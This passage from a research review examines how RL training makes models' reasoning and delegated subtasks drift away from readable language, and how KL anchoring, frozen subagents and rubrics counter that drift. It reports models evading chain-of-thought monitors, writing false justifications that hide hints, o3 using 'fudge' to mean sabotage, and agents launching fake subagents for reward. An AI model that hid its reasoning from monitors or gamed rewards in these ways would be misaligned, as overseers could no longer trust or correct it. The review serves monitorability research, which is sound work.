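Without a reward for readability, a model's written reasoning can drift, but this can't fully explain the drift, because Qwen's arithmetic stayed about as legible under RL as under fine-tuning with the same kind of reward. Something else must make unusual text more successful, or at least more common among successful attempts.

Task difficulty is the best-supported candidate explanation. The cleanest evidence comes from a Korean run in Cross-lingual Collapse, because the model and the language stayed the same. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K alone, Qwen wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, the share after the same number of steps was 14.5%, and accuracy on a harder mathematics test was 46.7% instead of 27.1%. Wang and colleagues saw language mixing increase as logic puzzles grew from two characters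 to eight, and Jose found more illegible reasoning on harder questions even after adjusting for length.

Difficulty might matter so much because harder problems give the model fewer successful attempts to learn from. Sullivan and Koller's RL runs compared groups of 64 or 128 attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 64 contains about one success, and training makes everything in that text more likely, including its peculiar phrases. If a model succeeds 40% of the time, the group contains about 26 successes, and their peculiarities largely cancel out. This would also explain why different runs drift in different directions, since each run learns from its own lucky attempts. The explanation is a conjecture that Sullivan and Koller did not test.

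If task difficulty increases drift, the effect should fade when a task is too hard for the model to learn. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it succeeded too rarely for training to change it much. The risk of drift may be greatest on tasks that a model can only just learn.

This evidence gives much less support to pressure for brevity as a cause. A length limit rewards abbreviations, and Sullivan and Koller capped answers at 256 tokens, but many of their RL examples are wordier than the fine-tuned ones, with long phrases such as "The number of customers who bought 1 DVD each is 3". Jose found that reasoning became less legible as it went on, which looks more like a loss of control over long texts than an attempt to save words. However, none of these studies varied a length penalty, which might affect short requests to subagents quite differently.

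Rewarding readability directly can work. In the Ukrainian experiment, an extra reward for using the prompt's language almost completely prevented the switch to English, but accuracy dropped modestly. DeepSeek also reported a drop in performance when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. These results are compatible with Jose's finding that QwQ did no better with illegible reasoning, because reasoning in English helps a model whose Ukrainian is weak, while scattered nonsense has no demonstrated advantage. Keeping text readable may therefore reduce accuracy only a little when drift is accidental, but much more when a model has found a better way to reason.

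### Frontier models in late 2026

For the most capable models, concern has moved beyond strange wording to monitorability, which is roughly how well an overseer can identify what a model is doing, or is about to do, from what the overseer can see. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had already argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour is useful but may be fragile, and they urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

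In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that frontier reasoning models showed little ability to control what they wrote while reasoning. This is encouraging because a model that can't control its reasoning text will have trouble using it to deceive a monitor.

By November OpenAI was less optimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), its researchers studied two indirect signs of declining monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. They found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Models could also do more without written reasoning when they started from a better pretrained model, as measured by how well it predicts text. The researchers call both measures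 imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The pretraining result complicates the argument for relying on the starting policy. Better pretraining may improve a model's command of human language but also reduce its need to write out its reasoning. Its written reasoning could then stay readable while including less of the reasoning behind its answers.

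OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives similar evidence. It describes the model as "better at evading chain of thought (CoT) monitoring in some tests" than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make them monitorable are weakening. These statements concern what monitors can catch. They don't establish that the models' wording has become less legible, or that RL alone is responsible.

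Fluent reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), describes a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the result is hard to generalise. Exame also mentions other experiments in which reasoning sometimes helped a monitor catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

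RL can also reward explanations that don't match a model's reasoning. Exame recounts experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints. But failing to mention a hint is a rough measure of dishonesty. Exame also cites Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning a hint were judged faithful by other measures.

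This last problem probably affects requests to subagents less than it affects private reasoning. A model can solve a problem without writing down what decided its answer, but a subagent that receives only a message and some data has to get what it needs from them. The parent can still leave out the purpose of the work.

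## What happens to subtasks when delegation itself is trained

Training a model to delegate can change whether it hands work over, how long it keeps to a subtask, and how the model that reads the subtask interprets its words. Success rates can rise with any of these changes. For example, a model might delegate more often in ordinary English, or delegate as often as before but use words that no longer have their usual meaning. Researchers have measured how often models delegate and how long subtasks last much more closely than they have measured changes in meaning.

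### Getting a model to delegate

A model that is new to delegating may do better alone. To delegate, it has to split the task sensibly, explain each part and combine the answers, and a mistake at any stage can lose it the reward. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks alone and 50% by delegating. RL will push it towards working alone, even if with practice it would eventually have solved 80% by delegating. The weaker model in the Recursive Language Model experiments delegated in fewer runs after training than before, which is consistent with this effect.

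Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to run many subagents at once. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls it the clearest public example of a model trained to coordinate others. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang repeats these figures but does not treat them as independently confirmed. According to Zhang, the training reward combined the final result with helper terms for working in parallel and finishing subtasks, and the weight of the helper terms fell to zero during training.

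A temporary bonus for delegating can help a model through the early period when it delegates badly. In the example, a bonus of 0.2 would turn delegation's reward deficit of 0.10 into a lead of 0.10, so the model would practice delegating. Once delegation succeeds 80% of the time, it yields more reward than working alone, even without the bonus. A permanent bonus would keep rewarding the model for delegating tasks it could solve just as well alone.

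Even a temporary bonus can encourage fake parallel work, in which the caller launches subagents only to collect the reward. Rewarding finished subtasks removes the incentive to launch subagents that finish nothing, but the caller can still collect the reward by assigning easy, useless subtasks. RAO's child-count bonus had the same weakness. Fake work stops earning extra reward as the helper terms fade, although the model may keep doing it if it doesn't lower the remaining reward.

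### Rewarding the choice of subtasks

A subagent can succeed at what its parent asked even when the parent asked for the wrong thing. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods such as RAO. In the ledger example, a parent could ask one subagent to list the offices and another to name the months. Both would succeed, but the parent would be no closer to the total. A well-chosen subtask can also fail because the subagent adds incorrectly.

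The SERA method trains one model to split tasks, solve the parts and evaluate the results, with a separate reward for each ability. Out of every 20 updates, 16 train the model to carry out tasks, two to split them and two to evaluate the work. The evaluation uses a rubric, a short list of success criteria in ordinary language.

1. The parent writes a subtask and a rubric for it, with weights that add up to 1.
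2. The program freezes the rubric before the subagent starts, so that the parent can't fit the criteria to the result.
3. The subagent does its work. A separate call to the same model then decides whether it completed the subtask and gives each criterion a score from 0 to 1.
4. The subagent's reward is the weighted sum of those scores, or zero if it did not complete the subtask.

For the London payments, a rubric might give 0.6 for a correct sum, 0.3 for covering the whole year and 0.1 for returning a single number. A subagent that got the sum right but returned it in a paragraph would score 0.9.

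Rubrics from an untrained model helped little. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write better ones, using verdicts from outside. They copied the state of the environment at the moment of delegation, ran the same subtask eight times, and had a program or another language model judge which attempts succeeded. For each successful attempt $i$ and failed attempt $j$, the rubric's scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ incur a loss of

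$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j).$$

If the required margin $\delta$ is 0.2, a rubric that gives 0.7 to the success and 0.6 to the failure receives a penalty of 0.1. There is no penalty if the success scores at least 0.2 higher than the failure.

The researchers did not reward rubrics for success on the whole task, because the same weights are used to write the rubric and do the work. Rubric writing and task performance could co-adapt, raising scores without improving the work. When the researchers added a reward for rubrics that spread their scores widely, whether or not the better attempts scored higher, average success on the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

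The trained rubric improves how the model judges and carries out subtasks, but it doesn't directly reward the model for choosing the right ones. SERA has a separate reward for that. For a delegation $e$ in a tree of subagents, it is

$$r_e = R \times \frac{\text{leaves under } e}{\text{leaves in the whole tree}},$$

where $R$ is the result of the original task and a leaf is a model instance that launches no subagents. If the task fails, every delegation in the tree gets zero.

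This is a questionable measure of a good split. If a parent divides the ledger into London and Paris and each subagent works alone, each request earns 0.5. If the parent passes the entire ledger to one subagent, that subagent is the only leaf and the request earns 1. A pure hand-off therefore scores higher than a sensible division, although Gandhi and colleagues had told RAO's judge to fail such hand-offs on DeepDive. A subagent can also increase its share by cutting its work into more pieces, since every leaf counts equally. Lyu and colleagues list equal weighting as a limitation of the method.

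They tested SERA with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the crafting game and on TextWorld-Sync, where several agents prepare dishes in a shared world. These agents compete for tools and have to wait for one another, so their subtasks are less independent than the recipes in the crafting game.

| Training method | Crafting game | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubric scores, rubric writing untrained | 72.3% | 51.1% |
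| Rubric scores, rubric writing trained | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus the reward for splitting | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The evidence is better for training the rubrics than for the splitting reward. The splitting reward raised success from 5.4% to 22.9% on the hardest TextWorld-Sync tasks, but success fell from 92.6% to 85.0% on the medium tasks and from 11.5% to 6.1% on the hardest crafting tasks. Adding the splitting reward to plain RAO barely changed the averages. The reward may help mainly when subtasks depend on one another, as Lyu and colleagues conclude, but they tested only one model and two artificial games.

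SERA also reduced calls to the outside judge on TextWorld-Sync from about 148,000 to 36,000. This saves money, but the model that wrote a subtask is now usually the one that interprets it for grading, whereas RAO's outside judge had to understand each subtask to grade it.

A rubric could help a human auditor because it states in advance what counts as finished. But the ranking loss depends only on the scores, so criteria written in a private code would do equally well if the model applied them correctly.

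### Keeping or replacing a subgoal

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to set subgoals for itself. The same model carries out each subgoal and sees the whole task throughout, so this isn't full delegation. But subtask length is easy to observe, because the model has to state on every turn whether it is continuing with the current subgoal.

Each turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then a subgoal, then an action. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. The prompt defines a subgoal as a small objective that usually takes a few actions, and rules out both the full task and a single action.

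HiPER learns this choice by comparing two predictions. Let $V_{\text{new}}$ be the return that it expects if it writes a new subgoal now, and $V_{\text{old}}$ the return that it expects if it continues with the old one. The gain from switching is

$$\Delta = V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}.$$

If the model switches with probability $p$, the learning signal is $(1-p)\Delta$ when it chooses SWITCH and $-p\Delta$ when it chooses KEEP. Suppose the estimated value is 6 for a new subgoal and 5 for the old one, so $\Delta = 1$, and the model switches 30% of the time. SWITCH then gets a signal of $+0.7$ and becomes more likely, while KEEP gets $-0.3$. Separate signals train the text of a new subgoal and the individual actions.

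The benchmarks were ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a cup and putting it away, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. The best method without separate levels, GiGPO, reached 90.8% and 75.2%.

Part of this advantage came from writing subgoals down. On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO's success rate rose from 86.7% to 91.1% with HiPER's prompt, compared with 95.3% for HiPER. The prompt helped only after RL training. Before any RL, it lowered the model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%.

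Peng and colleagues describe the learned subgoals as meaningful and give example runs in support. In one, the agent adopts the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and keeps it while searching three countertops. As soon as it has the cup, it switches to a new subgoal and goes to the fridge. The first subgoal is easy to understand, but it doesn't quite match the behaviour it labels, because the agent drops it before cooling anything.

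### Subgoals that last one turn

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models with HiPER and counted how often they abandoned a subgoal after a single turn. By the end of training, this happened on 55% of ALFWorld turns and 60% of WebShop turns. ALFWorld subgoals lasted 1.7 turns on average, which together with the 55% figure implies that roughly nine in ten lasted one turn and a few lasted much longer.

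Their remedy, STAC, adds two penalties to the learning signal for the choice to keep or switch subgoals. It subtracts 0.1 when the model replaces a subgoal after one turn, and 0.1 when it keeps one that has already lasted eight turns or more. The researchers chose eight partly based on task length. An ALFWorld run allows 50 turns and a solved task has about 5.6 stages, or roughly nine turns per stage. STAC doesn't change the task reward or the learning signals for subgoal text and actions.

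With both penalties, the share of turns on which the model replaced a one-turn subgoal fell to 7% on ALFWorld and 15% on WebShop. Subgoals lasted an average of 4.0 turns on ALFWorld and 2.9 on WebShop. Success rates also rose.

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | GiGPO | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B, ALFWorld | 0.3% | 59.1% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen 0.6B, WebShop | 1.2% | 51.3% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
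| Llama 1B, ALFWorld | 1.8% | 12.5% | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 1B, WebShop | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 17.6% |

The figures for trained models are averages over three runs, using the best checkpoint from each. With so few runs, the uncertainty is large. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the 95% confidence interval for STAC's 8.1-point gain over HiPER is 0.2 to 16.0 points. At the final checkpoints, STAC still led in all four comparisons, by 7.8 to 23.2 points.

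Most of the gain seems to come from discouraging the model from switching subgoals too early. With Qwen on ALFWorld, the penalty for early switching alone raised the success rate to 89.2%, while the penalty for stale subgoals alone raised it to 84.1%, close to HiPER's 83.3%. The largest improvement was on tasks that require putting away two objects in turn, from 23% to 81%, although HiPER's results on these tasks varied enormously between runs.

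Longer subgoals were not always better. When Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues raised both penalties to 0.4, early switching fell to 2% of turns, but success dropped to 87.5%. They chose the 0.1 setting because it had the highest success rate on the same ALFWorld validation tasks, so that rate may be slightly inflated.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also set the original HiPER's KEEP penalty to zero in their main comparisons. Peng and colleagues had penalized every KEEP to stop the agent from holding one subgoal for a whole episode. In their ALFWorld tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a penalty of 0.3 raised success from 76.6% to 95.3%. This penalty works in the opposite direction from STAC, which gained by discouraging the agent from dropping subgoals too soon. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues leave open whether HiPER with a well-tuned penalty could match STAC.

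### How this differs from classical option collapse

One-turn subgoals look like the collapsed options of classical hierarchical RL, but they arise through a different mechanism. With an ideal higher level, Option-Critic's training could only make options more likely to stop. HiPER compares the old subgoal with the average new one the model would write, so training can make KEEP more likely when the old one is better.

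HiPER's training still doesn't favor a long subgoal over a short one that earns the same return. The prompt includes the full task, recent history and available actions on every turn, so the agent can often choose the right action whether its subgoal is a plan from several turns ago or a label it just wrote.

The short subgoals may also have been there almost from the start. In the first 20 updates of STAC's training, 55% of ALFWorld subgoals and 80% of WebShop subgoals lasted one turn, and these shares later fell to 27% and 36%. HiPER's frequent switching could therefore be early behavior that the reward did not correct, rather than a "collapse" from longer subgoals. If so, a KL penalty towards the starting policy could make the problem worse by preserving that behavior.

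Both teams used a KL coefficient of 0.01, but neither identifies the reference model, so it could be the starting policy or a later checkpoint. The sign in HiPER's printed loss would reward divergence from the reference, presumably a misprint, since the text says the term encourages closeness. The coefficient is also hard to compare with the earlier examples, which assumed rewards between 0 and 1, because HiPER gives a reward of 10 for success and then rescales its learning signals. These runs can't show whether penalizing divergence from the starting policy kept the subgoals readable.

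Before RL, the Qwen model solved only one of 384 ALFWorld episodes and three of 256 WebShop episodes. On ALFWorld, the nearest always-correct policy was therefore about 6 nats away. A starting policy this poor gives RL few good habits to reinforce, and a more capable model might keep its subgoals without special penalties. Still, the results show that a model with ordinary language pretraining can learn to solve most of a benchmark while its subgoals remain little more than labels for single actions.

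In one HiPER run, only 1.6% of structured outputs were valid by the end of training, so the program could hardly ever read the keep-or-switch decisions. Validation success was still 81.2%, even though each malformed output lowered the reward by 0.1. The success rate alone would not have revealed that the visible hierarchy had nearly disappeared.

### Frozen subagents as an anchor

STAC controls how long a subgoal lasts but not how it is worded. An agent could write "kestrel" as its subgoal, keep it for four turns, and avoid both penalties. Keeping words tied to their ordinary meanings requires something else, such as a reader that doesn't change during training.

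Kimi K2.5's subagents were frozen at an older checkpoint, so its caller could earn reward only through requests that checkpoint could carry out. If the caller began to write "kestrel" for the London payments, the subagents could not learn the label through training. The caller would have to explain it in the message, where a person could also read it.

A frozen subagent and a KL penalty discourage different changes. The penalty lowers reward for improbable wording, even if every reader would understand it. With a frozen subagent, the caller loses reward when the subagent misinterprets a request, which can happen with ordinary wording. Suppose the caller starts to write "London total" when it needs only the total for January to June. The penalty may be small, because both the phrase and requests for a London figure were common at the start. But a frozen subagent adds up all twelve months and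 returns 300 instead of 120, so the caller's final answer is likely to be wrong.

This anchor keeps requests usable by one older model, which doesn't guarantee that people can understand them. A language model may easily handle abbreviations, code fragments and several languages in one line, so "LDN H1+H2, int only" could work as well as a full sentence. RL might also discover phrasings that succeed because of a quirk in that checkpoint. In the picture game that Lazaridou and colleagues studied, freezing the listener usually improved human understanding, but mostly by only a few points.

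A frozen subagent limits how much a caller can shorten its instructions, but trainers have an incentive to replace it with a newly trained one that does better work. Each new subagent can follow the instructions its predecessor was receiving, which may already have drifted from ordinary language. Repeated replacement could therefore allow the gradual shortening that a permanently frozen subagent would limit.

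### Checking what agents mean by a word

A model can use ordinary words in new senses, which may mislead a reader who knows only the usual ones. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used words such as "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage". The model wrote this reasoning for itself, but Schoenegger and colleagues expect messages between agents to face the same pressure.

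One proposed test checks whether two agents use a term in the same way. For example, one agent might tell another to flag "high-risk" cases, but one of them takes the term to cover any concern and the other only severe ones.

1. Choose a sample of cases and ask each agent, separately, whether "high-risk" applies. An agent may also answer that it is neutral.
2. Count how often the agents contradict each other among the cases where both gave a definite answer.
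3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of contradiction.
4. Approve the term if the limit is low enough, say 5%, and if both agents gave definite answers often enough.

By the paper's formula, passing this test with a 5% threshold and 95% confidence takes at least 52 comparisons, even if the agents never contradict each other. In a simulation with six colour terms, the researchers changed how one agent used a term after it had been approved. Disagreement on the approved vocabulary rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, then returned to about 2% after a repeat test removed the term. In a content moderation task with fine-tuned language models, restricting decisions to approved terms cut disagreement by 51%.

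Trainers could adapt this test to delegation by making the starting policy one of the two agents. If the trained model and the starting policy disagreed about which ledger entries "the London payments" covers, training would have changed what the phrase means to the model. Two copies of the trained model would be a poor choice, because both could have learned the same private meaning for "kestrel" and would then agree every time. Even agreement with the starting policy would show only that the two models share a meaning, so people would still have to check that it matches their own.

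Peng, Mohajer Hamidi, Lyu and their colleagues measured success, and in some cases how long subgoals lasted or how well rubric scores tracked results. None of the three teams reports measuring whether people understood the subtasks. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving a person the delegated message and the same data as the subagent, asking them to do the work, and comparing the results. Someone who reads "add up the London payments" should return 300, while someone who reads "kestrel" would have to guess.

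## Experiments in which a penalty kept agents close to human conventions

Between 2019 and 2023, several teams trained agents for tasks that depend on shared conventions, and some then had the agents play with people. Most of the tasks were games, and the networks were small by current standards. These experiments are still the best evidence for anchoring, because they compare agents penalized for moving away from a fixed reference with similar agents trained without the penalty.

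### Diplomacy without human data

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them simultaneously. An order can tell a unit to move or to support the move of another unit, including another player's. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must infer one another's plans from moves on the board. A support order works only if it exactly matches the supported move, so if two allies each expect the other to lead an attack, both orders fail.

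Early neural-network agents for Diplomacy learned from human play. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then used it as the starting point for RL through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, from random weights using only self-play and no human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. Strange play did not put it at a disadvantage because two opponents have nothing to coordinate.

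In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. An agent as good as the other six would average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent, plans one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The "human-start agent" in the table is a version of the new method that began with such networks.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
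|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% or 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played poorly among human-like players, which did even worse among copies of DORA. Two runs of DORA also played badly together, and which run scored lower depended on which one supplied the six copies. Self-play had apparently given each run its own conventions. Similarly, the arithmetic models that Sullivan and Koller trained by RL had trouble following their sibling runs.

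The human-start agent did best when the researchers never updated the network that proposed moves in training games, and when they stopped training early. Keeping part of the agent fixed therefore contributed to its success, along with its human starting point.

### A penalty on planning

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to combine strong play with human habits. They began with an imitation policy, a network trained to predict people's moves. It predicted well but played weakly, while ordinary search played better but less like a person. Their agent planned one turn ahead, and its planning objective was the expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the imitation policy. This is the penalised objective described earlier, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, but the agent applied it when choosing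 moves, not during training.

Suppose that in some position people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B has an expected score 0.05 higher. If the other players' behaviour stays the same, the agent's odds in favour of A are

$$9\,e^{-0.05/\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the agent still chooses A about 5.5 times as often as B. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it chooses B about 16 times as often as A, and at $\lambda = 0.001$ it almost always chooses B.

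With $\lambda = 0.1$, the real agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as high. With a smaller penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% on score among human-like players and by about 6% on predicting human orders. DORA matched human orders only 29.1% of the time, and the human-start agent matched them 37.8% of the time.

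The method guarantees that, in the long run, the agent's divergence from the imitation policy is at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper limit on the reward. Like the similar limit on language drift, this rules out almost nothing at $\lambda = 0.001$. The benefit at the smaller setting probably came from positions in which several orders were nearly equally good, so that even a weak preference for the familiar one could determine the agent's choice.

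Jacob and colleagues found something similar in chess and Go, using a standard search method that implicitly contains a KL penalty. Search raised move-prediction accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The KL divergence here took its arguments in the opposite order, with the human policy first. Jacob and colleagues did not find that the exact form mattered much for their purposes.

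### A penalty during training, and a tournament with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the penalty to self-play with their agent Diplodocus, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

1. The researchers trained an imitation policy on human games and kept it fixed as the reference.
2. During self-play, each simulated player drew a value of $\lambda$ from a small set. A player with a high $\lambda$ kept to human habits, while one with a low $\lambda$ put more weight on its score.
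3. The agent planned its moves against this mixture of players, since it couldn't know which kind it was facing.
4. For its own moves in a real game, it used a low $\lambda$.

The values in training were 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High, and 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low. Both played with a $\lambda$ of 0.0001 after the first turn. In the example above, that setting would make A and B equally likely if B's advantage were only 0.0002, so the penalty did little to restrain the agent's own moves directly. The agent's expectation that other players would follow human conventions gave it much more reason to respect them than the penalty did.

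The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The ranks are based on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions. The standard errors on the scores are 3 or 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large enough to be credible despite these problems.

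BRBot's results help explain that gap. It trained with no penalty on its own moves, in games where the other six players stayed close to the imitation policy. It scored 10 points more than DORA and 4 points less than Diplodocus-High. On these rough figures, most of the improvement came from training with human-like players, which did not require a penalty on the agent itself.

Another comparison in the same paper is more favourable to the penalty. An agent called DNVI started from the imitation policy and trained by self-play with no penalty for departing from it, and its play became less human as training went on. Diplodocus-High, trained with the penalty, improved its score and kept predicting human moves well. In games among a varied group of artificial agents, Diplodocus-High scored 28% and DNVI 15%. A version of DNVI with its proposal network frozen during self-play reached 20%. Starting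 from a human imitation policy wasn't enough to keep DNVI's play human, which counts against relying on pretraining alone.

Three expert players also judged the tournament agents from their games, with the names hidden. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### Choosing between equally good conventions

In Diplomacy, an agent that ignores human conventions loses support and so scores fewer points. But in the ledger example, "kestrel" and "add up the London payments" can earn the same reward. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, studied games closer to the ledger example and used a language model to choose between equally rewarded options.

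The first game, Say-Select, has two players, Alice and Bob, and five numbered balls. Only Alice can see which balls are worth +1 and which are worth −1. She says a number, and Bob either takes a ball or quits. Each ball he takes goes back on the table worth −1. The natural convention is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number. But there are 120 ways to match the five numbers with the five balls, and all of them work equally well, including ones in which Alice says 1 to mean ball 4.

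Hu and Sadigh gave a 6-billion-parameter language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", along with Alice's latest number, and recorded how probable it found each reply. Bob then chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda \ln p_{\text{LLM}}(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the reward he expects from action $a$ and $\lambda$ was 0.25. Suppose the language model gives the named ball a probability of 0.8 and quitting 0.05. The named ball then gets a bonus of $0.25 \ln 16$, or 0.69, over quitting. If Alice repeats a number because no good balls are left, taking the ball costs a full point, so quitting wins. Reward could therefore teach Bob when to quit, which the language model could not work out, while the language model settled what the numbers meant.

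All ten training runs learned the natural convention. Ordinary Q-learning, the same method without the language model, also found perfect strategies, but these used arbitrary codes.

The second game was *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other hints about colour or rank. Experienced players often use a colour hint to mean "play this card" and a rank hint to mean "keep this card", though the reverse works just as well. Hu and Sadigh asked GPT-3.5 whether each action fitted a written instruction describing one of these conventions. They gradually reduced the weight of its answers during training.

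The agents followed whichever convention their instruction described, and their scores barely dropped. Out of a possible 25 points, agents playing with copies of themselves averaged 23.96 without an instruction, 23.78 with the colour instruction and 23.92 with the rank instruction. They also kept to the convention after the penalty, which was stronger early in training, had weakened. That makes sense if both players had already adopted the convention, because neither would gain by abandoning it alone.

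Playing with people was much harder. Ten people each played one game with the ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person not told | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person told | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

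The instruction made a very large difference, though only ten people took part. Training the agent towards a convention that people use made it easier to play with only once they knew which convention it was. Delegation has an advantage here because an English-speaking auditor already knows what "add up the London payments" means. The auditor may still need an explanation of why the parent split the work as it did.

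Hu and Sadigh also tried adding the language model's preferences to agents that had already been trained without them. This lowered the agents' scores when playing with copies of themselves and did little to help them play with instructed agents, so it could not replace building the convention into training.

In these experiments, the penalty pulled agents toward a separate language model with an instruction in its prompt, rather than toward their starting policy. The *Hanabi* agents began as networks from an earlier project. People who train models to delegate could use the same design, with a reference model instructed to write requests that an outside auditor could follow. The penalty would then favour clear requests even if the starting policy tended to produce unclear ones.

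### A hierarchy anchored to skills without words

KL penalties can also help hierarchies that contain no language. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, trained a two-level system for simulated navigation and robotics. The lower level turned a short list of numbers into a fixed-length sequence of actions, which they called a skill. A separate network, the skill prior, learned from recorded behaviour which skills were likely in each situation. If a robot is holding a kettle, for instance, moving it is more promising than trying to open a microwave that is already open.

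On a new task, a high-level policy chose the skills and received a KL penalty for moving away from the skill prior. The program adjusted the penalty's weight to keep the divergence near a target. The tasks were to cross a large maze, stack blocks and operate kitchen equipment in an unfamiliar order. Only the full method learned to cross the maze. A version that had the same skills but no prior over them rarely stacked a block, because random skills seldom produced useful behavior.

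These results, from three runs per method, are good evidence that an anchor makes a hierarchy easier to train, but they provide little evidence about readability. Each skill was still a row of numbers, and Pertsch and colleagues left skills with recognisable meanings to future work. The prior was learned from human behaviour only for the kitchen tasks, where people operated the robot. A planning program produced the maze data, and a script produced the block-stacking data. *ASPiRe* (Xu, Veloso and Song, 2022) later trained several specialised priors and let the system learn how much weight to give the KL divergence from each. A penalty preserves what its reference contains, so it can keep subtasks readable only if the reference already writes them readably.

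### Pretrained speakers who train together

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes the experiment most like self-delegation. The researchers linked two translation networks, both of which had already learned to translate from human examples. The first translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. The researchers then trained the networks together and rewarded the first when its message helped the second predict the correct German sentence, whether or not the message was still English.

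They measured both translations with BLEU, a score based on the overlap with a human translation.

| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Fluency reward added | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Fluency and picture rewards added | 23.65 | 27.87 |

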